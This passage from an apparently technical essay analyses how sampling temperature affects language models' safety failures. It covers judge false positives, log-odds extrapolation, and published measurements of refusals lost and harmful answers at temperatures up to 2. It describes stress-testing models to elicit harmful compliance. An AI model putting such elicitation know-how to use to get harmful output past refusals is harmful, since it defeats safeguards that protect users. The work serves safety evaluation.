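As in hardware tests, the definition should name each failure mode of interest so that evaluators can count each one separately. If a model produces gibberish in a third of its responses at T = 2 and harmful answers in 1%, the combined failure rate mostly reflects gibberish, which may almost never occur in deployment. The definition also has to specify how to classify borderline cases. In Larsen's data, counting hedged answers as safe instead of unsafe lowered the share of prompts with inconsistent results from 17.8% to 11.4%.

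Larsen used language models as judges to label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. There was no label for gibberish, so a judge would have had to put an incoherent response in one of these three categories. A test at T = 2 would need a fourth label for such responses. Larsen also excluded responses for which the judge returned no valid label, fewer than 0.1% of the total. Excluding them hardly matters when about one response in twenty is a failure, but 0.1% is a thousand times larger than a failure rate of one in a million. A tester looking for failures that rare has to decide in advance how to treat unlabelled responses, and probably has to read them.

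### False positives set a floor

Judges make mistakes, and for rare failures their false positives can outnumber the real failures. If the true failure rate is p, the judge detects a fraction s of failures and wrongly flags a fraction f of safe responses, then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

When p is very small, the measured rate is close to f whatever p's exact value. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand will wrongly flag about a thousand in a million, alongside perhaps one real failure. The tester could subtract f from the measured rate, but would have to know f extremely precisely. Estimating a false positive rate of one in a thousand to within one in a million takes about a billion responses already known to be safe, according to the sample-size formula that Kim and colleagues use.

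Larsen's results suggest that judge error rates well above one in a million are realistic. Two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 responses. The Llama judge labelled 1,955 as full compliance and the Claude judge 2,915, but they agreed on only 1,417. There were no human labels to show which judge was right. If the Llama judge was always right, the Claude judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the other responses. If the Claude judge was always right, the Llama judge wrongly flagged 1.7%. Many of these responses to harmful requests were hedged, and a judge would probably make fewer mistakes on clearer cases.

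The Claude judge also gave different labels to some identical responses to the same prompt. This happened in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge ran at the default temperature of 1.0, which Larsen thinks probably contributed. Greedy decoding would reduce this noise, but it would not fix mistakes the judge makes every time. Testers also cannot use it with a judge such as Fable 5.2, whose temperature they cannot lower.

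Judge error is one reason to prefer an accelerated test, because at high temperature real failures can far outnumber false positives. Suppose token C is the failure, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses. Direct counting at T = 0.5, without truncation, would give about 0.104%, 23 times the true rate of 0.0045%. Measuring at T = 1 and T = 2 and extending a straight line in 1/T would give 0.0099%, about 2.2 times the true rate. But this assumes the false positive rate is the same at every temperature. Strange text at T = 2 might cause more judging errors, so the tester should check a sample of the judge's labels at each temperature.

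False positives are still a problem when the tester checks the prediction at the deployment setting. The tester can address this by having people read every response the judge flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, three million responses would produce about 3,000 flags, which is a lot of reading but feasible. Reading the flagged responses would not recover failures the judge missed, so the tester also needs an estimate of s, for example from a set of known failures of the same mode.

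## How a failure's probability depends on temperature

If a failure depended on a single token with fixed logits, the softmax formula would determine its rate at every temperature, and two measurements at high temperature would be enough to calculate the rate at any other. Real failures are more complicated, but the same formula shows the possible size and direction of the resulting errors.

### One safe token and one failing token

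Suppose the model has to choose between one safe token and one failing token, and the safe token's logit is higher by D, the logit gap. The softmax formula makes the failing token exp(−D/T) times as likely as the safe one. If p is the failure rate, then

ln[p / (1 − p)] = −D / T

The left side is the log-odds of failure. Plotted against 1/T, it is a straight line with slope −D. This is the Arrhenius relation with the logit gap in place of the activation energy. In chemistry the relation is an empirical approximation, but here it is exact because the sampler computes its probabilities this way.

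With a gap of 12, the failure rate is 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at T = 1.5 and 2.5 × 10⁻³ at T = 2. The log-odds are −12, −8 and −6. A tester who has measured only the rates at T = 1.5 and T = 2 can see that the log-odds fall by 2 as 1/T rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The step from 2/3 to 1 is twice as large, so the log-odds should fall by another 4, to −12, which is correct. Seeing ten failures takes about 4,000 responses at T = 2 and about 1.6 million at T = 1.

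The log-odds follow a straight line, but the logarithm of the rate does so only approximately. The two are almost equal when failures are rare but differ when failures are common, as they often are at a test temperature. In the earlier example with three tokens, fitting a line to the logarithm of token C's rate gave a prediction 1.4 times too high. Using log-odds reduces that to 1.3 times. The remaining error arises because there are two alternatives to token C rather than one.

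If N failing tokens share the same gap, the log-odds become ln N − D/T. The line is still straight, but it no longer passes through zero at 1/T = 0, so a tester needs measurements from at least two temperatures to find it. Prompt Y from the first section had twenty failing tokens with a gap of 7 and failed 38% of the time at T = 2. A tester who had only that measurement and assumed the line passed through zero would predict a failure rate of 12% at T = 0.5, where the true rate is 0.0017%.

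Part of the barrier to a real failure also seems not to depend on temperature. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used data at T = 1 to predict how often open models give harmful answers at four other temperatures. The rule p(T) = p(1)^(1/T), in which log p is proportional to 1/T, overstated the effect of temperature. Keeping part of the barrier constant cut the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5. If the constant part is 2, close to the average Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the simpler rule would put the rate at T = 0.5 about seven times too low.

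Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tested the token-level law on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small open models that tend to get stuck repeating a phrase under greedy decoding. While a model stays in such a loop, its context and logits are known in advance. Any token other than the next one in the loop is an exit, and the exit with the smallest gap should set the slope at low temperature. Farid calculated the probability of leaving during one repetition from the stored logits and fitted a line to its logarithm against 1/T. The slope was typically within 6.9% of the smallest gap for GPT-2 and 5.7% for Pythia. Exit rates in sampled text were within two standard errors of the calculated probabilities in all 48 comparisons.

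This confirms the arithmetic more than it tests extrapolation, because Farid knew the logits and fitted the line at low temperatures, where one exit dominates. The experiment also shows gaps changing as text accumulates. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. The law holds exactly at a single position in a given text, but a response passes through many positions.

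### Adding a tail of gibberish

A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given position. If we add 50,000 of them to the example as failures, each with a gap of 25, any particular one is sampled about once in 72 billion draws at T = 1.

| Failure rate | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original failing token | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Gibberish tokens together | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.157 |
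| All failures | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.159 |

Gibberish makes up a tenth of the failures at T = 1 and almost 99% at T = 2. A line through the log-odds of all failures at T = 1.5 and T = 2 predicts a rate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1, but the true rate is about seven times higher. The prediction is also lower than the rate of the original failing token alone, so including gibberish in the count makes the model look safer.

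A third measurement might reveal the problem. At T = 1.25 the line predicts a failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the true rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, but a tester would need a large sample to distinguish rates this low and this close.

The error always has this direction when there is one safe token. Write β for 1/T and let the failing tokens have gaps D₁, D₂ and so on. The log-odds of failure are then

ln Σᵢ exp(−Dᵢβ)

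The slope of this curve at any temperature is minus the average gap among the failures that occur at that temperature. In the example, the average gap is 24.8 at T = 2, 23.6 at T = 1.5 and 13.3 at T = 1. Cooling removes the failures with large gaps fastest, so the average falls and the curve becomes less steep. The slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of the gaps among the failures, which cannot be negative, so the curve is convex. A straight line through two points on the curve therefore lies below it everywhere outside the interval between them, including at the cooler temperatures that a tester wants to predict. Extrapolating along this line is exact only if all the failing tokens have the same gap.

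Hardware engineers get the same bias when they pool failure modes, and their remedy of fitting each mode separately also works here. The ratio of original failures to safe draws is exp(−12/T), and the ratio of gibberish to safe draws is 50,000 × exp(−25/T), so the logarithm of each ratio is a straight line when plotted against 1/T. Extending the two lines to T = 1 and adding the predicted ratios gives the correct total, 6.8 × 10⁻⁶.

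The tester should compare each failure mode with the safe responses only, because gibberish makes up about 16% of the draws at T = 2 and makes every other outcome rarer. If the tester instead computes the log-odds of the original failure against all other draws, including gibberish, the line predicts a probability of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1, which is 40% too high.

### Averaging over prompts

A set of prompts can produce the same bias even when each prompt has only one failure mode. If one prompt in 1,000 has a gap of 5 and the others have a gap of 15, the average failure rate is 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ at T = 2 and 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ at T = 1.5. A line through these two points predicts a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1. The true rate is 7.0 × 10⁻⁶, more than five times the predicted rate.

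The vulnerable prompts cause 12% of the failures at T = 2 and 96% at T = 1. As long as failures are rare on every prompt, the average rate is close to a sum of exponentials with different gaps, so its logarithm is convex for the same reason as before. Reading the failed responses would not reveal this, because every failure could be of the same kind. The tester has to record which prompt produced each failure and extrapolate the rate separately for each prompt, or for groups of prompts with similar gaps, before averaging.

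Prompts that fail at T = 1 mainly because of a few unlucky wordings are therefore easy to miss in a high-temperature test. A tester who sampled 100,000 responses from this set at T = 2 would see about 63 failures, but only seven or eight would come from the prompts that matter most in deployment.

### Several safe tokens

The error can go in either direction when the model has many acceptable ways to continue. Suppose the earlier example, with a single failing token and a gap of 12, also has 1,000 harmless but unusual tokens, each 10 logits below the best one. These tokens take about 4% of the probability at T = 1 and 87% at T = 2. At T = 2 they reduce the failure rate to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, about an eighth of what it was without them. A line through T = 1.5 and T = 2 then predicts a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ at T = 1, about five times the true rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶.

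In general, the curvature of the log-odds is the variance of the logits among failing tokens minus the variance among safe tokens, with each group weighted by its probabilities at that temperature. Extrapolation underestimates the failure rate if the failing tokens' logits vary more, and overestimates it if the safe tokens' logits vary more, as happened slightly with token C. A tester who can read the logits can calculate both variances at any one position, but a tester who sees only text cannot assume the error goes in either direction.

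### How much weight the tail gains

The gap of 25 in the gibberish example was an invented number, but recent measurements give some idea of what real tails look like. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits at thousands of positions in ten books for ten small open models. The top 2,000 logits fell almost linearly with the logarithm of rank:

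logit at rank r ≈ μ − α ln r

Here μ depends on the context, and each model's average slope α was between 1.41 and 1.70. Applying softmax makes the probability of the token at rank r proportional to r^(−α/T), so raising the temperature brings the exponent closer to zero.

The table below takes α = 1.6 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and assumes that the relation holds for all of them.

| Share of probability | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
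|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 43.8% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Ranks 2 to 100 | 51.7% | 41.2% | 15.7% |
| Ranks 101 to 2,000 | 3.8% | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| Ranks above 2,000 | 0.7% | 24.1% | 59.6% |

The sum of r^(−α/T) over all token ranks r converges only if T is below α, which is between 1.4 and 1.7 for these models. Above that point, the total weight of low-probability tokens keeps growing with the size of the vocabulary. A test at T = 2 is in this range, so most of the tokens it samples are ones the model ranks far down.

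The last row is the least certain, because Narashiman and colleagues fitted only the top 2,000 ranks. They used the relation to fill in the rest of the vocabulary and got probabilities close to the real ones at T = 1, but the far tail has so little weight at that temperature that errors in it hardly affect the result. Within the top 2,000 alone, the share of probability on ranks above 100 still rises from 3.9% at T = 1 to 56% at T = 2.

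If the relation continues, the token at rank 50,000 trails the top token by about 17 logits rather than 25, and the gibberish example understates the problem. Gaps also vary widely across the tail, which makes the curve bend, so it would be wrong to give all 50,000 tokens the same gap. At positions where the next token is nearly certain, as in the middle of a common phrase, the tail's probability stays small even at high temperature.

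### The slope for a whole response

A failing response usually involves many tokens, and no single gap describes it. There is still an exact formula for how fast its probability changes with temperature. Let ℓₜ(j) be the log-probability of token j at step t when T = 1. At another temperature, the logarithm of the probability of a complete response is a sum over its steps:

ln P(response) = Σₜ [β ℓₜ(yₜ) − ln Σⱼ exp(β ℓₜ(j))]

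where yₜ is the token that the response has at step t. Increasing β slightly changes the first term in each bracket in proportion to ℓₜ(yₜ). It changes the second in proportion to the average of ℓₜ over all the tokens the model might have drawn at that step. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing responses, and the derivative of the logarithm of a sum is a weighted average of the individual derivatives. So

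d ln P(failure) / dβ = average over failing responses of Σₜ [ℓₜ(yₜ) − expected ℓₜ at step t]

The sum measures how much more or less probable a response's tokens are than the tokens the model typically draws in the same positions. Its average over all responses is zero. If failing responses score −8 on average at T = 1, then cooling to T = 0.9 raises β by 0.11 and lowers the failure rate by about 59%. Anyone with access to the log-probabilities can calculate the slope from failing responses collected at one temperature. Comparing it with the slope between two test temperatures shows whether the curve bends.

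Tolman's theorem in chemistry is a close counterpart. As *From the Kinetic Theory of Gases to the Kinetics of Rate Processes* states it, the activation energy read off an Arrhenius plot is the average energy of the molecules that react minus the average energy of all the molecules. An unlikely token corresponds to a high-energy molecule.

Raising the temperature makes a failure more common only if the sum is negative, which means that failing responses are less probable, token by token, than typical text at that temperature. This is usually true of failures that a model has been trained to avoid. But if the greedy response is the failure, raising the temperature can make it less common. For example, if a failing token leads the safe one by 2 logits, the failure rate is 98% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Repetition loops also become less common as temperature rises. In Farid's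 samples from GPT-2, 68% of texts ended in a loop at T = 0.3, at most 6% at T = 0.7, and none at T = 0.9 or above.

A set of prompts can contain both types. If the greedy response fails on one prompt in 10,000, the failure rate for the whole set approaches 10⁻⁴ as the temperature falls, no matter how steeply the failure rate on the other prompts declines. A line fitted to measurements at high temperature, where the other prompts cause most of the failures, would continue below that level.

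The curvature of the logarithm of the failure probability is exactly the variance of the summed score among failing responses, minus the token-by-token variance of ℓₜ added up along those responses. The second term bends the curve downward, so a failure that needs several unlikely tokens in a row can curve the opposite way from the gibberish example. The earlier failure that needs five tokens in a row, each with a probability of 6% at T = 1, has only one failing response, so the first term is zero and the curve bends downward. A line through T = 1.5 and T = 2 predicts a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1, which is 40% higher than the true rate of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷.

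### Why whole texts do not follow a Boltzmann distribution

Temperature sampling differs from applying the Boltzmann formula to whole responses, with negative log-probability as the energy. The Boltzmann formula would give each complete text a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the text's probability at T = 1. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls this the power distribution and attributes the difference to normalisation: temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to add up to one at every token, while the power distribution is normalised once, over all complete texts.

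*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*, and texts of length two. At T = 1, 60% of texts start with *a* and 40% with *b*. After *a*, the next token is *a* with a probability of 90%, and after *b* both tokens are equally likely. The table shows the paper's result for T = 0.5 and adds one for T = 2.

| Share of texts starting with b | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
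| Temperature applied to each token | 30.8% | 40% | 44.9% |
| Temperature applied to the whole text | 21.3% | 40% | 47.7% |

A sampler that works token by token compares 60% with 40% at the first step and ignores what can follow. The whole-text version also considers that *a* leads to one very probable text and *b* to two less probable ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods generally give different distributions. It notes that low-temperature sampling favours tokens with several unlikely continuations, while the whole-text version favours tokens with a few likely ones.

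The difference can even reverse the effect of cooling. If the model in the example instead starts with b 60% of the time and with a 40% of the time, the most probable complete text is aa, at 36%, but greedy decoding starts with b and produces a text with a probability of only 30%. Raising the temperature slightly lets the sampler sometimes start with a, which makes the average text more probable. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in Pythia-70M in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. At some temperatures close to zero, the model's average energy rose as the temperature fell, which cannot happen in a physical system that follows the Boltzmann distribution.

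Results from statistical physics therefore do not automatically apply to sampled text. In a true Boltzmann distribution, each text would have a fixed energy, and the curvature of the log-odds would again be the difference between the variance for failing texts and the variance for safe ones. If a single safe text dominated, a line extrapolated from high temperature could only underestimate the failure rate. Ordinary sampling does not guarantee this, as the example with five unlikely tokens shows.

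A failure can also depend on the model starting with a less likely word. Suppose a prompt's most likely first word leads to safe text, but a less likely one leads to text that often fails. Changing the temperature then changes both how often the model starts with each word and how often the text that follows fails. The tester measures only the combined failure rate, so its slope against temperature mixes the two effects.

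### Longer responses saturate sooner

A failure that can happen at any token becomes more likely as the response gets longer. If each token has a probability q of being a slip, and slips are independent, then the probability of at least one in n tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A slip with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per token at T = 1 has a gap of about 9.2 if there is one safe alternative. The next table shows how temperature affects it in a 500-token response.

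| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips per token | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.99% |
| Responses with at least one slip | 4.9% | 66% | 99.3% |

Between T = 1 and T = 2, the failure rate per token rises about a hundredfold, but the rate per response rises only twentyfold because it cannot exceed 100%. A tester who extrapolates linearly from the log-odds of the per-response rate at T = 1.5 and T = 2 predicts a rate of 0.035% at T = 1, which is about 140 times too low. Extrapolating from the logarithm of the rate instead gives 29%, which is six times too high.

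The tester can avoid this error by working with −ln(1 − P), which is almost exactly the expected number of slips per response. It is 1.08 at T = 1.5 and 4.98 at T = 2. Extending a line through the logarithms of these numbers to T = 1 gives 0.050 slips per response, or a failure rate of 4.9%, which is correct. The method needs a test temperature at which a fair number of responses have no slips. At T = 2, only seven responses in 1,000 have none, so a small error in counting them greatly changes the result.

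The temperature at which saturation sets in depends on the length. Farid derives a formula for how hot the sampler must be to leave a repetition loop within a given number of attempts, and the same algebra applies to slips. Half of all responses contain at least one slip when

T ≈ D / ln(n / ln 2)

For a gap of 9.2, this temperature is 2.15 for responses of 50 tokens, 1.40 for 500 tokens and 1.04 for 5,000 tokens. So a test temperature that works for short answers can be much too high for a model that reasons at length before answering.

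Real gaps vary between positions, so the expected number of slips is a sum of exponentials with different gaps. The logarithm of this sum is convex, so a line fitted at high temperature and extended to lower temperatures will again tend to fall below the true value, even after the correction for length.

One slip also makes later slips more likely. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, measured how evenly models spread their probability over possible next tokens as the temperature rises. The spread grew slowly at first and then sharply. When they had a model follow the text it produces under greedy decoding and calculated the spread at the same high temperatures, it stayed low. A higher temperature flattens the distribution in both cases, so most of the sharp rise must come from the sampled text, which has become so odd that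 no next token is clearly more probable than the rest.

To explain this, Du and colleagues built a simple model with 10 proper tokens and 30,000 improper ones whose logits are 10 lower. In it, an improper token, or slip, roughly doubles a small chance that the next token will also be improper. A slip rate of 1% becomes 2% after one slip and 3.9% after two, and falls back when the model recovers. This doesn't change the probability of at least one slip, because the rate rises only after the first one. But the probability of a failure that takes several slips will rise faster with temperature than the formula for independent slips predicts.

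Accumulated slips can also make a failure disappear at high temperature, because an answer must be coherent to count as harmful and a long response is difficult to keep coherent. Suppose a harmful answer begins with the failing token from the earlier example, with a gap of 12, and must then continue for 200 tokens without any of the 50,000 gibberish tokens. Its probability is 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1 and peaks at about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ near T = 1.5. It falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ at T = 2, because almost every response turns to gibberish long before the end.

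The slope formula explains the reversal. At T = 2, typical text is so improbable that a coherent harmful answer is more probable per token, and further heating makes the harmful answer rarer. A tester who saw no harmful answers at T = 2 would therefore have learned almost nothing about the rate at T = 1. The turning point may come earlier in practice, since Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, found that the text of a small Pythia model changes from repetitive to incomprehensible at around T = 1. At T = 1.5 the same failure is about 30 times more common than at T = 1, far less than the factor of 55 that the gap alone would give. Because the curve flattens as it nears its peak, extrapolating a line through T = 1.25 and T = 1.5 gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at T = 1, more than twice the true rate.

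## Measured curves: refusals and harmful answers

Published measurements mostly show that temperature affects safety failures less than the softmax formula predicts for failures with a large logit gap, which should become far more common as the temperature rises. Language models that fail to refuse harmful requests often do so several per cent of the time even under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature usually changes that rate by less than a factor of three, and in some tests lowers it.

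### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, the work closest to the hardware analogy, sends a model the same prompts many times and counts the failures. In a calibration run on Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google, the failure rate was about 5.5% at T = 0 (greedy decoding), 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1.0. The acceleration factor from T = 0 to T = 1.0 was therefore only 1.4. Seeing 100 failures would take about 1,800 responses at T = 0 and 1,300 at T = 1.0.

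This curve is much flatter than a single logit gap would produce. With one safe token and one failing token, a failure rate of 7.6% at T = 1.0 corresponds to a logit gap of 2.5, which would give 2.7% at T = 0.7 and zero at T = 0. The measured curve is probably flatter because most of the failures came from prompts whose greedy response already fails. These prompts keep the failure rate above zero even at T = 0, and raising the temperature to 1.0 added only about two percentage points.

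The choice of prompts mattered more than the temperature. Broadwater then compared four models on 90 other prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark. On these prompts, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time at T = 0, or 3.5 times as often as in the calibration run.

The other three models were GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Broadwater tested all four at T = 0, 0.5 and 0.8, with the same number of responses from a given model at each temperature. For GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma, the changes in failure rate were small compared with the confidence intervals. GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8, so testing this model at a higher temperature would have found fewer failures.

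Most of that fall came from a drop in gibberish. A language model judged each response, and Broadwater counted everything except safe, coherent text as a failure. At T = 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS 20B's responses were gibberish, 1.3% were harmful and 0.5% were "non-refusals", which avoid giving harmful instructions but never explicitly decline. All failures together came to only about 3% at T = 0.8, so the gibberish must have at least halved. The judge was told to count repetitive nonsense and cut-off sentences as gibberish, so part of the cause may be that higher temperatures tend to break repetition loops. Harmful answers could have become more or less common without changing the total much.

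The definition of failure also determines how much riskier one model looks than another.

| What counts as a failure at T = 0 | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful answers and non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, non-refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

All three rows describe the same 9,000 responses from each model. Gemma produced almost no gibberish but many non-refusals, so the ratio between the two models rises to 11.4 when non-refusals count as failures and drops to 2.5 when gibberish counts as well. Comparing failure rates from two studies therefore requires knowing how each defined failure before attributing a difference to temperature.

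The 9,000 responses also contain less information than 9,000 independent responses would, because they are 100 repeats of 90 prompts at T = 0, where repeats are nearly identical. If every repeat were an exact copy, the test would amount to 90 observations, and the standard error of Gemma's 19.5% would be about 4.2 percentage points instead of the 0.4 points for independent responses. Broadwater's confidence intervals for the temperature comparison account for this repetition by resampling whole prompts. But repeats at T = 0 still provide little information about failures that happen by chance, because greedy decoding removes almost all randomness.

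In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a shorter account of the same project, Broadwater (2026) writes instead that failure probabilities in the four-model comparison rise with temperature. That analysis drew 100 responses per prompt at T = 0 but 20 at T = 0.8. The comparison with equal numbers of responses is the better evidence, and it shows no general rise.

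Broadwater raises the temperature to expose failures and does not extrapolate from the failure rates measured there. The results give no reason to think that dividing those rates by a fixed acceleration factor would predict the rates at deployment settings. The factor would be 1.4 for one model in one test, close to 1 for three models in another, and about 0.4 for GPT-OSS 20B.

### Less stable refusals without more compliance

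In a study first released in 2025 and revised in October 2026, Larsen measured how often a model changes its decision about the same harmful request. For each of the four models at each temperature, Larsen counted how many of the 876 requests had five responses that did not all receive the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance).

Averaged over the models, this share was 7.8% at T = 0, 13.9% at T = 0.3, 16.8% at T = 0.7 and 19.4% at T = 1.0. Just over half of the increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3. A temperature this low can change a decision only if the alternatives are close in probability, which suggests that many of these requests were nearly tied between two kinds of answer. The judge's inconsistent labelling accounts for some of the changes at T = 0.

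Decisions can become less stable without becoming more harmful on average. A request that the model always refused at T = 0 may get one harmful answer in five at T = 1.0, while another that always got a harmful answer may get one refusal in five. Both then count as unstable, but the average failure rate across the two is unchanged. In Larsen's data, the highest temperature had the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%. The label counts for the four models imply an average of about 6% over all temperatures.

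Larsen cautions that this may reflect incoherent text rather than safer behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, was also among those whose output La Rosa found to degenerate between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 without truncation. The kind of request may matter too. About an eighth of the prompts asked for copyrighted material, and these had a compliance rate of 46%, enough to account for most of the full compliance. Reciting a passage word for word is harder when unlikely tokens are sampled more often, so a higher temperature could reduce this failure well before the text becomes incoherent. Requests related to self-harm, by contrast, got almost the same label every time.

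Earlier research reported that changing the decoding settings alone can weaken a model's refusals. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated part of that work with two Llama 2 chat models and 100 harmful prompts. They drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 decoding settings, and also tested temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. The probability that a single response was harmful stayed around 20% under most settings and differed from that only at the highest temperatures.

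The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among the 49 responses did rise with temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues found that higher temperature lowered the failure rate on many prompts but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly above zero. These small increases have a large effect on the share of prompts with at least one failure. A prompt with a 2% failure rate has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure in 49 draws but hardly affects the average failure rate.

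A higher temperature therefore helped to find prompts that can fail, but barely raised the average failure rate. The average also doesn't show the acceleration on individual prompts. If the failure rate rises tenfold on one group of prompts and falls by the same number of percentage points on another group of equal size, the acceleration factor for the whole set is 1.

### Refusals at temperatures up to 2

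Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of temperatures in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. Their method is meant to prevent the loss of refusals at high temperatures by first checking whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. They also sampled seven open models without this check at T = 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with ten responses to each of 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. For the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, they counted how many of the sampled responses were still coherent refusals.

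Of the prompts the models refused under greedy decoding, they still refused an average of 96.8% at T = 1.0, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2.0. The loss rate, or share of refusals lost, therefore rose from 3.2% to 4.9% to 8.1%, an acceleration factor of about 2.5 for a doubling of the temperature. Counting only greedy refusals removes the floor that flattened Broadwater's curve, because the loss rate on these prompts is zero at T = 0. Even so, the loss rate rose more slowly than it would with a single logit gap, which would turn 3.2% at T = 1.0 into 15% at T = 2.0.

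Truncation made these measurements possible, because a test without it at T = 2.0 would mostly produce gibberish. In a pilot, even with the default top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.0. Howard and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule for this model, p-less sampling, which adapts to how spread out the probabilities are. The other six models used top-k together with top-p, so the results apply to high temperature combined with these particular truncation rules.

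When a model no longer refuses a prompt at a higher temperature, it may give a coherent answer or produce degenerate text, and the rates of these two outcomes rise differently with temperature. On prompts labelled harmful that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, coherent non-refusals rose from 4.3% at T = 1.0 to 5.6% and then to 6.2% at T = 2.0, a factor of 1.4. Degenerate or unclassifiable responses rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. Pooling the two gives a factor of 1.7, which counts some of the increase in degenerate text as an increase in unsafe answers.

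The wording of the refusals changed much more than the decision to refuse. The share of Qwen's samples that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, and less conventional refusals accounted for most of the difference. At T = 2.0, on a smaller set of harmful and harmless requests, 43% of the samples for refused prompts differed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, but many of those still refused in other words. Because an unlikely first token often still leads to a refusal, the probability of departing from the usual wording is much higher than the probability of a failure.

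The models' internal activations support the same conclusion. A simple classifier could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated any response. Sampling temperature affects only the choice of tokens after that point. If the refusal is largely determined by then, raising the temperature changes its wording more easily than it changes whether the model refuses. This explanation is tentative because the classifier's accuracy doesn't show what causes the model to refuse.

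Judging errors add further uncertainty. Howard and colleagues labeled refusals by a majority vote of three language models and compared the votes with human labels on 50 responses. The votes and human labels differed on five responses, which the models labeled as refusals and most of the human annotators did not. The true loss rates may therefore be higher than the measured ones. If unconventional refusals are the hardest to label, the error may also grow with temperature, which would make the measured curves flatter than the true ones.

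For a product, the more relevant number is often the failure rate over all harmful prompts, including those that the model already answers under greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues' figures for 1,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset imply that, averaged over the seven models, the share of responses that were not coherent refusals was 18.8% under greedy decoding and 22.5% at T = 2.0, only 1.2 times as high. At the higher temperature, models also refuse some prompts that they did not refuse under greedy decoding, which offsets some of the lost refusals. On harmful prompts from another dataset, for example, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% under greedy decoding and 85.1% at T = 2.0.

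Sampling can also produce harmful responses to prompts that the model answers harmlessly under greedy decoding. At T = 2.0, between 0.7% and 1.4% of responses to such prompts were harmful, depending on the model. The failure rate on these prompts is zero at T = 0, so the acceleration factor relative to greedy decoding is undefined.

### Trying the extrapolation

No published study appears to have predicted the rate of safety failures at a lower sampling temperature from measurements at higher ones, then checked the prediction by counting failures at the lower temperature. The figures from Howard and colleagues are detailed enough for a small test. The table shows the share of greedy refusals on WildJailbreak, including refusals of harmless prompts, that each model lost under sampling. The last column gives the loss predicted at T = 1.0 by extending a straight line in 1/T through the log-odds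 at T = 1.5 and T = 2.0.

| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | Factor, 1.0 to 2.0 | Predicted at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.6 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.5% | 5.1% | 7.0% | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.5% | 7.2% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 2.1 | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.0% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 2.3 | 4.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2.7% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
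| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.9% | 5.3 | 0.24% |

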